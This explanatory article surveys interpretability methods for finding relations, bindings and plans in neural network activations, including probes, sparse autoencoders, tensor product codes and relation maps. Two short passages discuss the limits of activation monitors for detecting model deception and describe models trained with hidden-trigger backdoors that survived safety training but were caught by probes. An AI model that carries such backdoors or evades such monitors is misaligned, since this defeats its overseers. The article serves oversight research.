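# Detecting relations, variable bindings and plans inside neural networks

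## Why knowing which concepts are present is not enough

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a neural network, has so far had most of its success with single concepts. In Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, researchers found a pattern of activity associated with the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they strengthened it, the model's answers drifted towards the bridge. But understanding a sentence, a computer program or a game of chess also requires knowing how its parts relate, such as who did what to whom, which value a variable has, or how one move prepares the next. Researchers now use a family of methods to look for such relations inside networks. The results matter for understanding how these systems work and whether people can supervise them by looking inside.

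### Activations, directions and how researchers find them

A neural network is made of layers, each of which takes in a vector (a list of numbers) and computes a new one from it. The vectors the layers compute are called activations. Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and keep one vector per token at every layer. Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to without overwriting it, so later layers can use what earlier layers computed.

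The usual starting assumption about these vectors is the linear representation hypothesis: each concept has a direction of its own, and an activation is a sum of such directions. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give a toy case with two numbers per vector. If the vector for "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and the vector for "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], then "dogs jump" gets [2.6, 1.5]. In the more general form each direction also has a weight:

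x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Here x is the activation, each v is the direction of one feature (a single represented concept), and each a measures how strongly that feature is present. Multiplying x by a feature's direction entry by entry and adding up the results approximately recovers that feature's a, provided that few features are active at once and their directions are nearly perpendicular. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions, so a network can hold more features than its vectors have entries, which is called superposition.

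A linear probe is the simplest tool that rests on this picture. A researcher collects activations for inputs with a known property, such as sentences with singular and with plural subjects, and fits a weighted sum of the entries that predicts the property. If the sum also predicts the property on new inputs, the property is linearly decodable. The researcher must know beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder removes that requirement. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time. People or other models label the directions afterwards by examining which inputs make each one active. An influential dictionary from 2023 had 4,096 features, and its 2024 successor had up to 34 million, according to *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026).

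*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a weak version of the hypothesis, on which some features are directions, from a strong version, on which all of them are. The weak version has plenty of support, including evidence of directions for sentiment, gender, and the latitude and longitude of places. The strong version has counterexamples, since some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformers. But even the curved cases do not cleanly refute it. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) cites a finding by Hindupur and colleagues that language models lay numbers out along a curve and still compare them using straight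 directions. A more basic gap would remain even if every concept had its own straight direction.

### A duck on a capybara

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) uses a duck and a capybara to illustrate why knowing which concepts are present is not enough. A network could represent a scene containing both animals by adding a duck vector to a capybara vector. Because addition ignores order, the sum would be the same whether the duck sits on the capybara or the capybara sits on the duck. Adding a third vector for "sits on" would not change this. The two activations would be identical, so neither a better probe nor the network's later layers could use them to tell the scenes apart.

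The same problem arises with 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, or with "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P". Neuroscientists and psychologists call this the binding problem, the question of how a brain that processes colour, shape and motion separately combines them correctly. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, trace its first statement for neural networks to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961. In their example, a network with features for red, green, apple and pear is shown a red apple next to a green pear. Its activation fits a green apple next to a red pear equally well.

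A transformer probably avoids this problem to some extent, because it keeps a separate vector for each token and can leave "duck" and "capybara" in their own places. But single vectors also hold arrangements. McCoy and colleagues gave seven language models sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" and kept only the activation at the full stop. They trained a separate decoder to write out the whole sentence from that vector. On these simple sentences, the decoder was right every time, at every layer they tried. The nouns all came from one list of 80 occupations, any of which could help any other, so the decoder could not have guessed who helped whom from plausibility. If the vector had been a plain sum of the three word vectors, the decoder would have had only a 50% chance of putting the nouns in the right order.

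A sum of features can still record who helped whom if every combination has its own feature, such as spy-as-helper or poet-as-helped. Sparse autoencoders may do something like this. A small dictionary might contain circle, square, red, blue and green, while a larger one has room for a single red-circle entry, which training favours because it encourages using few entries at a time. Such an entry records which colour goes with which shape, but it doesn't show that a red circle and a red square have anything in common. *PolySAE* (2026) argues that a standard sparse autoencoder gives no way to break "Starbucks" into its parts, or to distinguish a phrase with real internal structure from words that merely tend to occur together.

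The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn considered the one-feature-per-combination idea in 1988, as part of a general challenge to neural networks as models of the mind. They argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Symbols explain this easily, because both sentences have the same parts in different positions. Features like John-as-agent are not enough, because they can't distinguish "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" from "John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally". Both sentences contain the same two agents, the same two patients, a loving and a hating. Telling them apart takes features such as John-as-the-one-who-loves-Mary, and the number needed soon approaches the number of possible sentences. The 80 nouns and 16 verbs in the tiny test set above already allow about 100,000 sentences.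 Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a symbol system, but they thought the explanation would then lie in the symbols, with the network serving only as hardware.

Smolensky had offered a reply even before the challenge appeared. In *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* (1987), he argued that a vector can encode a structure if each element is combined with a vector for its position before the results are added. He combined them with an operation called the tensor product. "Duck" combined with "on top" differs from "duck" combined with "underneath", so the two scenes get different vectors without a separate feature having to be learned for each pairing. This showed what networks could do in principle, but whether trained networks do anything similar is an empirical question. McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky,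 now defend the middle position that language models have symbol-like structure that is real but approximate. If so, Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that structure is needed but wrong that networks merely implement it.

### Who deceives whom

This matters for oversight because many of the things an overseer would like to know are propositions. Suppose a monitor watches a model's activations for the concepts of deception, the model and the user. All three are present when an activation encodes "the model deceives the user", but also when it encodes "the user deceives the model", which might only describe the model noticing a trick question. A list of active concepts cannot distinguish the two, whether or not some existing readout can. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same point with "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans", and adds that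 a system may represent a war as something that has happened, as something to suppose for the sake of argument, or as a goal.

Concept-level monitoring is still useful in some cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave on a hidden trigger. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but linear probes predicted almost perfectly when the trigger had taken effect. That task required only one yes-or-no fact, whereas an overseer needs more information to know what a model intends to do, and to whom.

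### Bindings, relations and plans

The simplest kind of structure is a binding, a link between things that belong together. Suppose a program contains the lines x = 3 and y = 5. A model cannot compute x − y from the active features x, y, 3 and 5 alone, because x = 5 and y = 3 would activate the same four features. It must also represent which value goes with which variable, though it doesn't need to put the pairs in any order.

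Relations have a direction. In "the spy helped the poet", the spy is the helper and the poet is the one helped. Relations can also be nested. In "the spy who helped the poet avoided the baker", the phrase "who helped the poet" describes the spy, who is also the one avoiding the baker. Linguists draw this structure as a tree. A method that recovers only pairs, such as spy with helper and poet with helped, can miss it.

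Order matters in plans, as it does in sentences. A chess program might plan knight to f7 and then queen to h7, where the same two moves in the opposite order would lose the queen. But the main difficulty in detecting a plan is that the moves have not happened yet. A network has a plan only if it represents the later move in advance and that representation influences what it does on the way there. Activations can contain information about the future without a plan. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) warns that such information may reflect mere anticipation, or be a by-product of information that the model needs for the current word. For example, if someone in a story is putting on a coat, "outside" is a reasonable guess for what comes next, even if the model has not planned the next event.

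### Decodable, in the claimed format, and in use

When researchers report that a network "represents" a binding, a relation or a plan, they may mean that someone can decode the information from the activations, that it is there in the format they claim, or that the network itself uses it. Surprisingly often, some of these are true and others are false.

Decodability is the easiest property to establish and the easiest to overinterpret. The full-stop experiment, for example, shows that who helped whom can be recovered from one vector, but the researchers recovered it with a new six-layer network trained for that task. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves open whether the language model ever uses the information.

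Format matters because a vector can encode the same facts in different ways. If a network stores "spy" as the second word, one can work out that the spy is the subject, even if the network stores nothing about subjects. McCoy and colleagues compared codes on more complicated sentences. A code based on each word's position, counted from both ends, matched the activations at the full stop much better than one based on the word's place in the syntax tree. Someone who decoded a syntax tree from these vectors and concluded that they contain one would probably have been wrong. However, when one of the models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, was given a task such as turning sentences into the passive, a code with grammatical positions matched best across all its input tokens. Testing for the wrong code can also make information look absent. Lee and colleagues recount that, in a network trained on the board game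 Othello, linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%.

Showing that a network uses a concept is harder than showing that the concept is present, because it requires editing the activations during a run to see whether the output changes. Probe results are poor predictors of what these edits will do. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes mismatches in both directions in networks that count objects in images. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the vectors at the objects' positions with high accuracy, yet swapping those vectors for ones from another run had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probes recovered little about the count, but the same kind of swap changed the answer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that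 category relations were linearly decodable in all four models it tested, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, edits along the decoded directions often gave little control over the words the model then predicted.

McCoy and colleagues found evidence that GPT-OSS uses the position-marking code they described. From that code, they calculated how the activations should change if an adjective moved from one noun to another, then made that change as the model processed "The economists stopped the polite tourists". The model then behaved as though the input were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 types of edit, in arithmetic, logic, code and language, the output changed as predicted about 90% of the time. This is stronger evidence than any probe could supply, mainly because they had worked out the edits in advance from a hypothesis about the code. An edit made without such a hypothesis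 proves less, because a vector that changes the answer when swapped may carry either the fact in question or only an intermediate signal that the computation needs.

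## How vectors can encode a structure

McCoy and colleagues could calculate their edits in advance because they had a formula for how GPT-OSS combines words with positions. Researchers have proposed several such formulas, and each predicts different probe results. In some, a single vector encodes the whole structure, while in others the structure is spread over the vectors of several tokens.

### A matrix for each position

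Suppose a network has to store an ordered pair, where x is the animal that chases and y is the animal it chases. A simple way to keep the order, which Wattenberg and Viégas call additive matrix binding, is to multiply each vector by a matrix of its own before adding:

r = Ax + By

Let cat = (1, 0) and dog = (0, 1). Let A copy a vector into the first two of four entries, and let B copy one into the last two. "Cat chases dog" then becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and "dog chases cat" becomes (0, 1, 1, 0), whereas plain addition gives (1, 1) for both. (The verb is the same in both sentences, so the example ignores it.)

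A researcher can read the parts back with inner products, multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results, just as for a single feature. The inner product of r with A·cat, which is (1, 0, 0, 0), shows whether the cat is chasing. It is 1 for "cat chases dog" and 0 for "dog chases cat". The inner product of r with B·cat, which is (0, 0, 1, 0), shows whether the cat is being chased. It is 0 for "cat chases dog" and 1 for "dog chases cat".

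A network can encode positions without reserving separate entries for each one. If A and B are random rotations of a high-dimensional space, they turn the features into two sets of directions that are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the same inner products still work approximately. The features interfere with each other because twice as many directions share the space, and a longer list needs even more directions.

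The same method can store a tree. Each parent's vector is M₁c₁ + M₂c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the vectors of its left and right children, and the vectors are computed from the leaves up to the root. In the root's vector, the right child of the left child is multiplied by M₁M₂, and the left child of the right child is multiplied by M₂M₁. The two positions stay distinct because the order of matrix multiplication generally matters.

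Transformers have the operations needed for this. For each token, an attention layer takes information from other tokens, multiplies it by learned matrices and adds the result to the token's residual stream. Wattenberg and Viégas warn that the parallel is inexact, because each attention matrix can carry only part of a vector and the outputs of different matrices may overlap.

### Tensor products

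Additive binding treats every position as a separate case, with a matrix that need not resemble any other. Smolensky's tensor products use a vector for each position instead. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, describes a structure as a set of roles, such as agent and patient, each with a filler. The outer product f ⊗ r combines a filler vector f with a role vector r. It is a table containing every entry of f multiplied by every entry of r. Adding up the tables for all the pairs gives the tensor product representation of the whole structure:

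M = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

With the same two animals and the role vectors agent = (1, 0) and patient = (0, 1), the matrix has a row for each animal and a column for each role.

| | Cat chases dog | Dog chases cat |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Matrix M, cat row | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Matrix M, dog row | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Agent recovered from M | (1, 0), the cat | (0, 1), the dog |

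The last line of the table comes from an operation called unbinding. To find who fills a role, multiply M by a vector u whose inner product is 1 with that role and 0 with every other role. All the other fillers then drop out of the sum:

Mu = f₁(r₁·u) + f₂(r₂·u) + … = the filler of the chosen role

In this example the role vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, so each can serve as its own u. Multiplying the first matrix by (1, 0) gives the cat's vector, and multiplying the second by (1, 0) gives the dog's.

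When role vectors overlap, multiplying by a role's vector no longer recovers exactly what fills that role. If the patient vector is (0.6, 0.8), for example, the matrix for "cat chases dog" has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying it by the agent vector gives (1, 0.6), which is the cat vector plus 0.6 times the dog vector. Multiplying it by u = (1, −0.75) instead gives exactly (1, 0), the cat vector. Smolensky proved that such a u exists for every role if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

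If a network has more roles than dimensions to represent them, it cannot meet that condition, and some leakage is unavoidable. Smolensky estimated this leakage for role vectors with N entries that point in random directions. The number of pairs that fit before the total leakage is as large as the correct answer grows with the square root of N, and is about 13 for N = 100. Smolensky considered this estimate very conservative because many of the errors cancel. Beyond that number of pairs, the memory gradually becomes less accurate, unlike a row of slots, which cannot hold any more pairs once it is full.

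Tensor products and additive binding are closely related. Reading down the columns of the matrix for "cat chases dog" gives (1, 0, 0, 1), the same four numbers as before. In general, combining a filler with a fixed role amounts to multiplying the filler by a matrix specific to that role. The tensor product also gives similar roles similar matrices. Wattenberg and Viégas doubted that tensor products map naturally onto today's networks, which usually have no step that computes them. But an attention head that always copies the subject of a sentence would need only the matrix for subjects.

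The table can also be too large, since fillers with 1,000 entries and roles with 100 give 100,000 numbers, far more than a typical activation holds. McCoy and colleagues therefore flatten the table and multiply it by another matrix, which can shrink it. They point out that all the major rival schemes for combining vectors by multiplication are special cases of this method. So a good fit is evidence that the network uses roles and fillers, but it does not show which of these schemes the network uses.

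A tensor product doesn't help if the roles are too coarse. In one of Fodor and Pylyshyn's two sentences, John loves and Bill hates, and in the other they swap. With only the roles agent, patient and verb, the two sentences still get the same sum. One solution is to build roles from smaller parts. Smolensky describes an earlier model with roles such as loves-agent, which are products of a verb and a grammatical role. John is then bound to loves-agent in one sentence and to hates-agent in the other.

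### Links between tokens

A transformer can instead keep each word's information at its own position and mark which words belong together. In "the black cat chased the white dog", the vectors for "black" and "cat" might share one tag, and those for "white" and "dog" another. A later layer determines whether two tokens belong together by extracting their tags with a fixed matrix and checking whether the tags are similar. There is evidence that some language models do this.

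The tags can be arbitrary and may differ from one sentence to the next, provided that different tags in the same sentence are far enough apart. A linear probe trained at the token "cat" might therefore find no consistent direction for "this cat is black", even if the model always encodes which animal is black. Matching tags are also symmetric, so they can show that the cat and the chasing belong together but not that the cat does the chasing. A pointer avoids this symmetry because one token stores the position of the other.

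Alternatively, the relation may lie in the geometry between two token vectors. In this case one vector is roughly a fixed transformation of the other:

tᵢ ≈ Atⱼ + b

Each relation has its own matrix A and vector b, which are the same for every pair in that relation. For "capital of", the same A and b would have to map France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo. The mapping has a direction, because the same A and b would not normally map Paris back to France. Distances between token vectors can also encode relations, and probes for syntax trees use them, but a distance is the same in both directions.

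### One concept, several directions

If networks combine features in these ways, methods that look for one direction per concept should fail predictably. Wattenberg and Viégas predicted two such failures in 2024, in arguments they called "conjectural". One was that a sparse autoencoder would find several directions for the same concept. They named these directions echo features.

The prediction follows from a simple case of additive binding, z = x + Ay. Suppose that x and y are both sums of a few features drawn from the same list of m directions:

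x = a₁v₁ + … + aₘvₘ and y = b₁v₁ + … + bₘvₘ

Substituting these into z gives

z = a₁v₁ + … + aₘvₘ + b₁(Av₁) + … + bₘ(Avₘ)

If A is a random rotation, the directions Av₁ to Avₘ are nearly perpendicular to the original ones. An autoencoder is trained only on z, which has the same form as an ordinary sum of a few features out of 2m, so it should learn 2m entries. But v₁ and Av₁ stand for the same concept in different positions. In the four-number example, the two directions for the cat are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), and their angle doesn't show that both mean "cat". Someone who knew A could pair them up. Wattenberg and Viégas suggested looking for such a matrix as a test, because a single matrix that matched up many apparent duplicates would be strong evidence for echoes.

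Zhang and McCoy (2026) provide the closest later evidence in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. They fitted a tensor product formula to the activations of three language models and three sentence-embedding models, using sentences such as "the actor will see the chef" with 77 occupations and 5 verbs. The formula has one vector for "actor", whether the actor is subject or object. Probes calculated from the formula for each position were about as accurate as probes trained separately, so the directions for "actor as subject" and "actor as object" seem to be versions of the same vector. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found the same kind of relationship among 192 directions in a network trained on Othello.

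It is less clear whether trained autoencoders learn echoes. Zhang and McCoy calculated an autoencoder from their formula, with one entry for every word in every position, and it captured on average 96% of the variation in the activations. Normally trained autoencoders also had features that tracked these word–position pairs, with scores of 73 to 98% depending on the model. But the score only measures how often a feature is more active when a pair is present than when it is absent. A feature for "actor" in any position would score nearly as high as one specific to "actor" as subject, because few of the sentences without "actor" as subject have it as object.

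Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested another consequence of the additive picture. If "yellow" simply adds its features to those of "shovel", a yellow shovel should keep all the features of a shovel. Sufficiently wide autoencoders behaved this way on artificial data built from known directions, but not on real language models. For the language models, they took 200 nouns, put up to five adjectives before each, and recorded which autoencoder features were active at the noun. Adding adjectives typically switched off 20 to 60% of the features active for the noun alone.

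This is evidence against simple addition, at least as measured with autoencoders, but it doesn't establish what happens instead. Perhaps a specific "yellow shovel" feature replaces the general "shovel" feature. If that were the main cause, autoencoders designed to discourage this replacement should have lost noticeably fewer features, but Bolik and colleagues found broadly the same pattern in them. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer, so the model may already have used them. Some of the lost features may also be unrelated to shovels. "Shovel" comes straight after "a" in one prompt and after "yellow" in the other, so a feature for nouns that follow an article should be active only in the first.

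### Why a good probe can be a poor control

Echoes could also complicate steering. Wattenberg and Viégas noted several reports of a "predict/control discrepancy", in which the best direction for predicting a model's behaviour differed from the best one for changing it. In their hypothetical example, a layer adds a transformed copy of the previous token's vector to each token. Toxicity then has two directions at every token, v for a toxic current word and Av for a toxic previous word.

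If we train a probe at the last token of each prompt, and that token is always a harmless word such as "the", the probe learns only Av, because the current word is never toxic. The probe may predict toxic output very well, but steering along its direction may work poorly if later layers respond mainly to the current word. For example, if a unit of v raises the toxicity of the output by 3 and a unit of Av raises it by 1, a unit push along the probe's direction raises toxicity by 1, while a push of the same size along the best mixture, three parts v to one part Av, raises it by about 3.2.

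*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) confirms that the discrepancy is common. It compares a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment. The range runs from the mean difference, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, to a direction that also corrects for how the activation's entries vary together. The best direction for detection differed from the best one for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, and the best steering directions were consistently closer to the mean difference.

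The best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best direction for controlling it, even when the concept is represented along only one direction. Suppose a concept adds 1 to the first entry of a vector and nothing to the second, and both entries contain the same random noise. Subtracting the second entry from the first cancels the noise, so (1, −1) is an excellent probe. But the right vector for adding the concept is (1, 0), because adding (1, −1) would also change the second entry, which has nothing to do with the concept.

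A probe can also detect something that only correlates with the behaviour. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) raises this possibility after trying to make a model answer correctly more often. It tested seven ways of choosing or training a direction, including using the weights of a probe that predicted success. The outputs changed, but in these small tests none of the seven consistently improved success on new questions. The gap between predicting success and controlling it is therefore real, but it is weak evidence for echoes.

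### Relations with no direction to find

The other predicted failure is that the search for features would entirely miss some relational information, which Wattenberg and Viégas called dark matter. One source is the number of combinations. If a network multiplies features in pairs, 10,000 concepts give up to 100 million pair directions, and most pairs are rare. In their example, "inspiring" and "architecture" might each be common enough for an autoencoder to learn, while "inspiring architecture" is not. More data would help with rare pairs but not with arbitrary tags, which have no fixed meaning for anyone to name.

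Researchers can still measure how much of this information a representation contains. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) defines conditional binding information as what a representation reveals about the objects in a scene beyond what follows from the features present. To apply this definition to the cat and the dog, suppose that both are present and each is equally likely to be the chaser. Plain addition contains zero bits of binding information, because (1, 1) fits both cases, while the tensor product contains one bit, which is enough to tell which animal is chasing the other. To estimate the amount in a real network, researchers have to train a probe, and the estimate depends on what that probe can compute. If the network links words by arbitrary tags, a probe that reads one token at a time could detect none of this information, while one that compares two tokens could recover the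 whole relation.

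## Probes for trees and relations

*A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) used the structural probe, the best-known early probe that compares two tokens, to look for whole syntax trees. In these trees, a line joins each word to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of lines on the path between them. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", the distance from "was" to "chef" is one, while the distance to "store" is four, even though "store" comes right before "was". A model with this information could work out that the chef, rather than the store, was out of food.

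### Trees as distances

The structural probe consists of one matrix B, which is the same for every sentence. It multiplies the difference between two words' activations, hᵢ and hⱼ, and the squared length of the result should match the number of steps between the words:

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ steps from word i to word j

Researchers fit B to sentences that linguists have annotated with trees, minimizing the average gap between the two sides over all pairs of words. The matrix is necessary because activations encode much more than syntax, and B can discard the rest.

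In the sentence "Dogs often bark", both "dogs" and "often" depend on "bark". The activations might be (1, 0, 2) for "dogs", (0, 1, 4) for "often" and (0, 0, 6) for "bark", where the third entry only records the word's position in the sentence. If B keeps only the first two entries, the squared distances between the words match their distances in the tree exactly.

| Pair | Steps in the tree | Squared distance before B | Squared distance after B |
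|---|---|---|---|
| dogs, bark | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| often, bark | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| dogs, often | 2 | 6 | 2 |

To turn distances into a tree, a program links the closest pair of words, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any link that would close a loop. The result is called a minimum spanning tree. After B, the program correctly links both "dogs" and "often" to "bark". Before B, it would link "dogs" to "often" and "often" to "bark", which only follows word order.

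Squaring the distances helps because trees don't fit well into ordinary space. If the distances were not squared, the three words would have to lie on a straight line, and a word with three dependents would have no correct position. Squaring lets each dependent have its own perpendicular direction. Hewitt and Manning reported only that squared distances worked considerably better in practice.

They tested the probe on BERT, an early transformer from Google, and ELMo, an older model with recurrent layers. The table gives the share of links the probe recovered from the annotated trees, along with the scores of four baselines.

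| What the tree came from | Links recovered |
|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next, no probe | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8% |
| Averages of those vectors, weighted towards nearby words | 51.7% |
| Those vectors after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8% |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The untrained layer is the most informative baseline because it mixes information between words much as ELMo does but has learned nothing about language. The probe recovers 17 to 23 points more from the trained models, a difference that its own training cannot explain. The trees also need few dimensions, since letting B keep more than 64 to 128 of about 1,000 brought no further gain.

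### Adding direction and type

Distances are the same in both directions, so the structural probe gives the same tree for "the cat chases the mouse" and "the mouse chases the cat". Hewitt and Manning partly solved this with a second probe, which predicts a word's depth in the tree from the length of its transformed vector. Of two linked words, the deeper one is the dependent. The depth probe found the top word of the sentence 90% of the time in BERT-large, compared with 64% for the untrained layer. But depth cannot distinguish a subject from an object, because both sit one step below the verb.

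*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) presents the polar probe, which recovers the type of relation between two words from the direction between their vectors. In the "Dogs often bark" example, after B is applied, the vector from "bark" to "dogs" is (1, 0) and the vector from "bark" to "often" is (0, 1). If subjects lie in the first direction from their verbs in every sentence, and adverbs in the second, the direction identifies the type of relation. The vector from "dogs" to "bark" is (−1, 0), so the sign shows which word depends on which.

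The researchers trained B jointly on two objectives to obtain such a code. The first is the structural probe's distance objective. The second compares pairs of links, pushing links of the same type to point the same way and links of different types to be perpendicular. The polar probe recovered as many links as the structural probe and was far better at telling types apart. Given two links of the same type and two of different types, the matching pair was more similar 95% of the time with the polar probe, 74% with the structural probe and 80% with the raw activations, perhaps because nouns and verbs already form clusters. On an untrained language model, the polar probe scored 50%, which is chance. When a link counted as correct only if its type and direction were also right, the polar probe scored 70% on BERT-large, 61% on Mistral 7B and 63% on Llama 2 7B.

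Later tests found systematic errors that these averages hide. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested both probes on 80,000 constructed sentences. In "The mouse by the cat moves", the polar probe tended to link "moves" to "cat" as well as to "mouse", and it got such sentences wrong more often than right. When adverbs separated the subject from the verb, a gap of three words lowered accuracy by about 40 points. Accuracy depended little on how predictable the words were. The probes may link nearby words too often because most links in their training data join adjacent words, but the language models may also represent long-distance links less accurately.

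In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) scored each type of relation separately in five models. The structural probe was best at fixed phrases and passive auxiliaries, and worst at links between whole clauses, such as "the cookies burned because I forgot them". In BERT, three properties of a relation type explained 74% of the variation between types: the typical distance between the two words, the spread of that distance, and the variety of words that others depend on in that relation. A purely abstract representation of "subject of" should not depend so much on which verbs occur, so the trees in these activations seem to be only partly abstract.

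A mismatch with the annotated tree isn't always an error, though. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) tested 13 language models on sentences in which the annotated distance between an embedded subject and its verb stayed the same. In all of them, the probe's distance shrank in finite clauses (such as "that he left") and grew in infinitival ones (such as "him to leave"). A rival linguistic theory predicts this pattern, so the activations may contain structure that the annotations leave out.

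Outside syntax, the evidence is weaker. *H-Probes* (2026) applied distance and depth probes to two models' solutions to school maths problems. The probes did better than baselines with shuffled labels, but the best correlations with the true values were only 0.29 for distance and 0.52 for depth.

### Relations as maps

Factual relations need a different kind of probe. In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", the trumpet has no token yet, so there is no second word to compare with. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, took the activation s at the subject's last token, in a middle layer, and the final-layer activation o from which the model predicts the next token. Between the two lie many layers of non-linear computation. The researchers asked whether one affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a fixed vector,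 could replace all of it for a given relation:

o ≈ βWs + b

They calculated W from the language model instead of learning W through training. W is a Jacobian, a table of slopes that records how much each entry of o changes when an entry of s changes slightly. They averaged the slopes over eight examples, such as other musicians and their instruments, and calculated b from the same examples. The slopes were too small, so they multiplied W by a number β greater than 1.

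A map is faithful if its top prediction matches the model's for new subjects. Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. For 48% of the relations, the map reproduced the model's answers for more than half of the subjects. It failed on others that the model knew well. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method they tried matched its answers more than 6% of the time. The map did worst when the answers were names of people or companies, perhaps because there are too many possible names to encode linearly in one layer.

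The maps can also be run backwards to edit what the model believes about a subject. To make GPT-J say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, the researchers took the final activation o′ for Cat Stevens, a guitarist, and changed the activation for Miles Davis by

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

In practice, the edits used an approximate inverse. With settings chosen to make the edits work, their success had a correlation of 0.84 with faithfulness across relations. These edits are evidence that the model uses the information.

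But a map can work for a relation without representing it. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic were largely interchangeable, each giving the right answer about 65% of the time. They concluded that the maps mostly extract broad properties, such as gender or country. A map that returns a country for any subject doesn't show that the model distinguishes "was born in" from "is located in".

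More recent work suggests that success depends heavily on the subject. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) found that the maps matched OLMo 3 7B's answers 87.5% of the time for capital cities but only 7.5% for people's fathers. It then measured, without using the relation, how strongly a subject's activation favoured the model's answer after the neutral words "is known for". Across 28 relations, this measure correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. So a relation seems to be linear largely when its answer is among those the model most favours given the subject alone.

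Rohweder and colleagues also point out a weakness in the scores, which count only the first token of each answer. For 54 of 91 people, the model's prediction for where they studied began with "University", so a map that always produced this token would be faithful 59% of the time without identifying any university. This problem does not fully explain the maps' success. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), affine maps scored 33 to 37 points higher on average than a baseline that always gives the most common answer.

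Some of the original failures may also be due to too little data. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained maps on many more examples per relation and tested them on new subjects. These maps could take the subject's activation and directly predict the vectors the model uses to output the answer words, which Hernandez and colleagues had not managed to do. But more examples also give the map more opportunity to learn the relation by itself.

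### Did the probe learn the task?

The main objection to trained probes is that a probe can score well by memorising labels, even if the activations don't encode the property it is meant to detect. Suppose a probe labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, with 97% accuracy. The activations may encode parts of speech, or they may encode only which word is present, in which case the probe has memorised that "walk" is usually a verb. Either would give a high score on ordinary test sentences, because most of the words also occur in the training data.

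Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "walk" might always count as an adjective, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Since the labels have nothing to do with language, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. The selectivity of the probe is the difference between the two scores:

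selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For example, a probe that scores 97% on real labels and 92% on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points. A probe that scores 96% and 71% has a selectivity of 25 points, so its result is much better evidence about the activations. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were about as accurate as probes with several layers, but more selective. When selectivity is low, the property may still be present, but as Barez and colleagues put it, we cannot tell whether the probe relied on something else.

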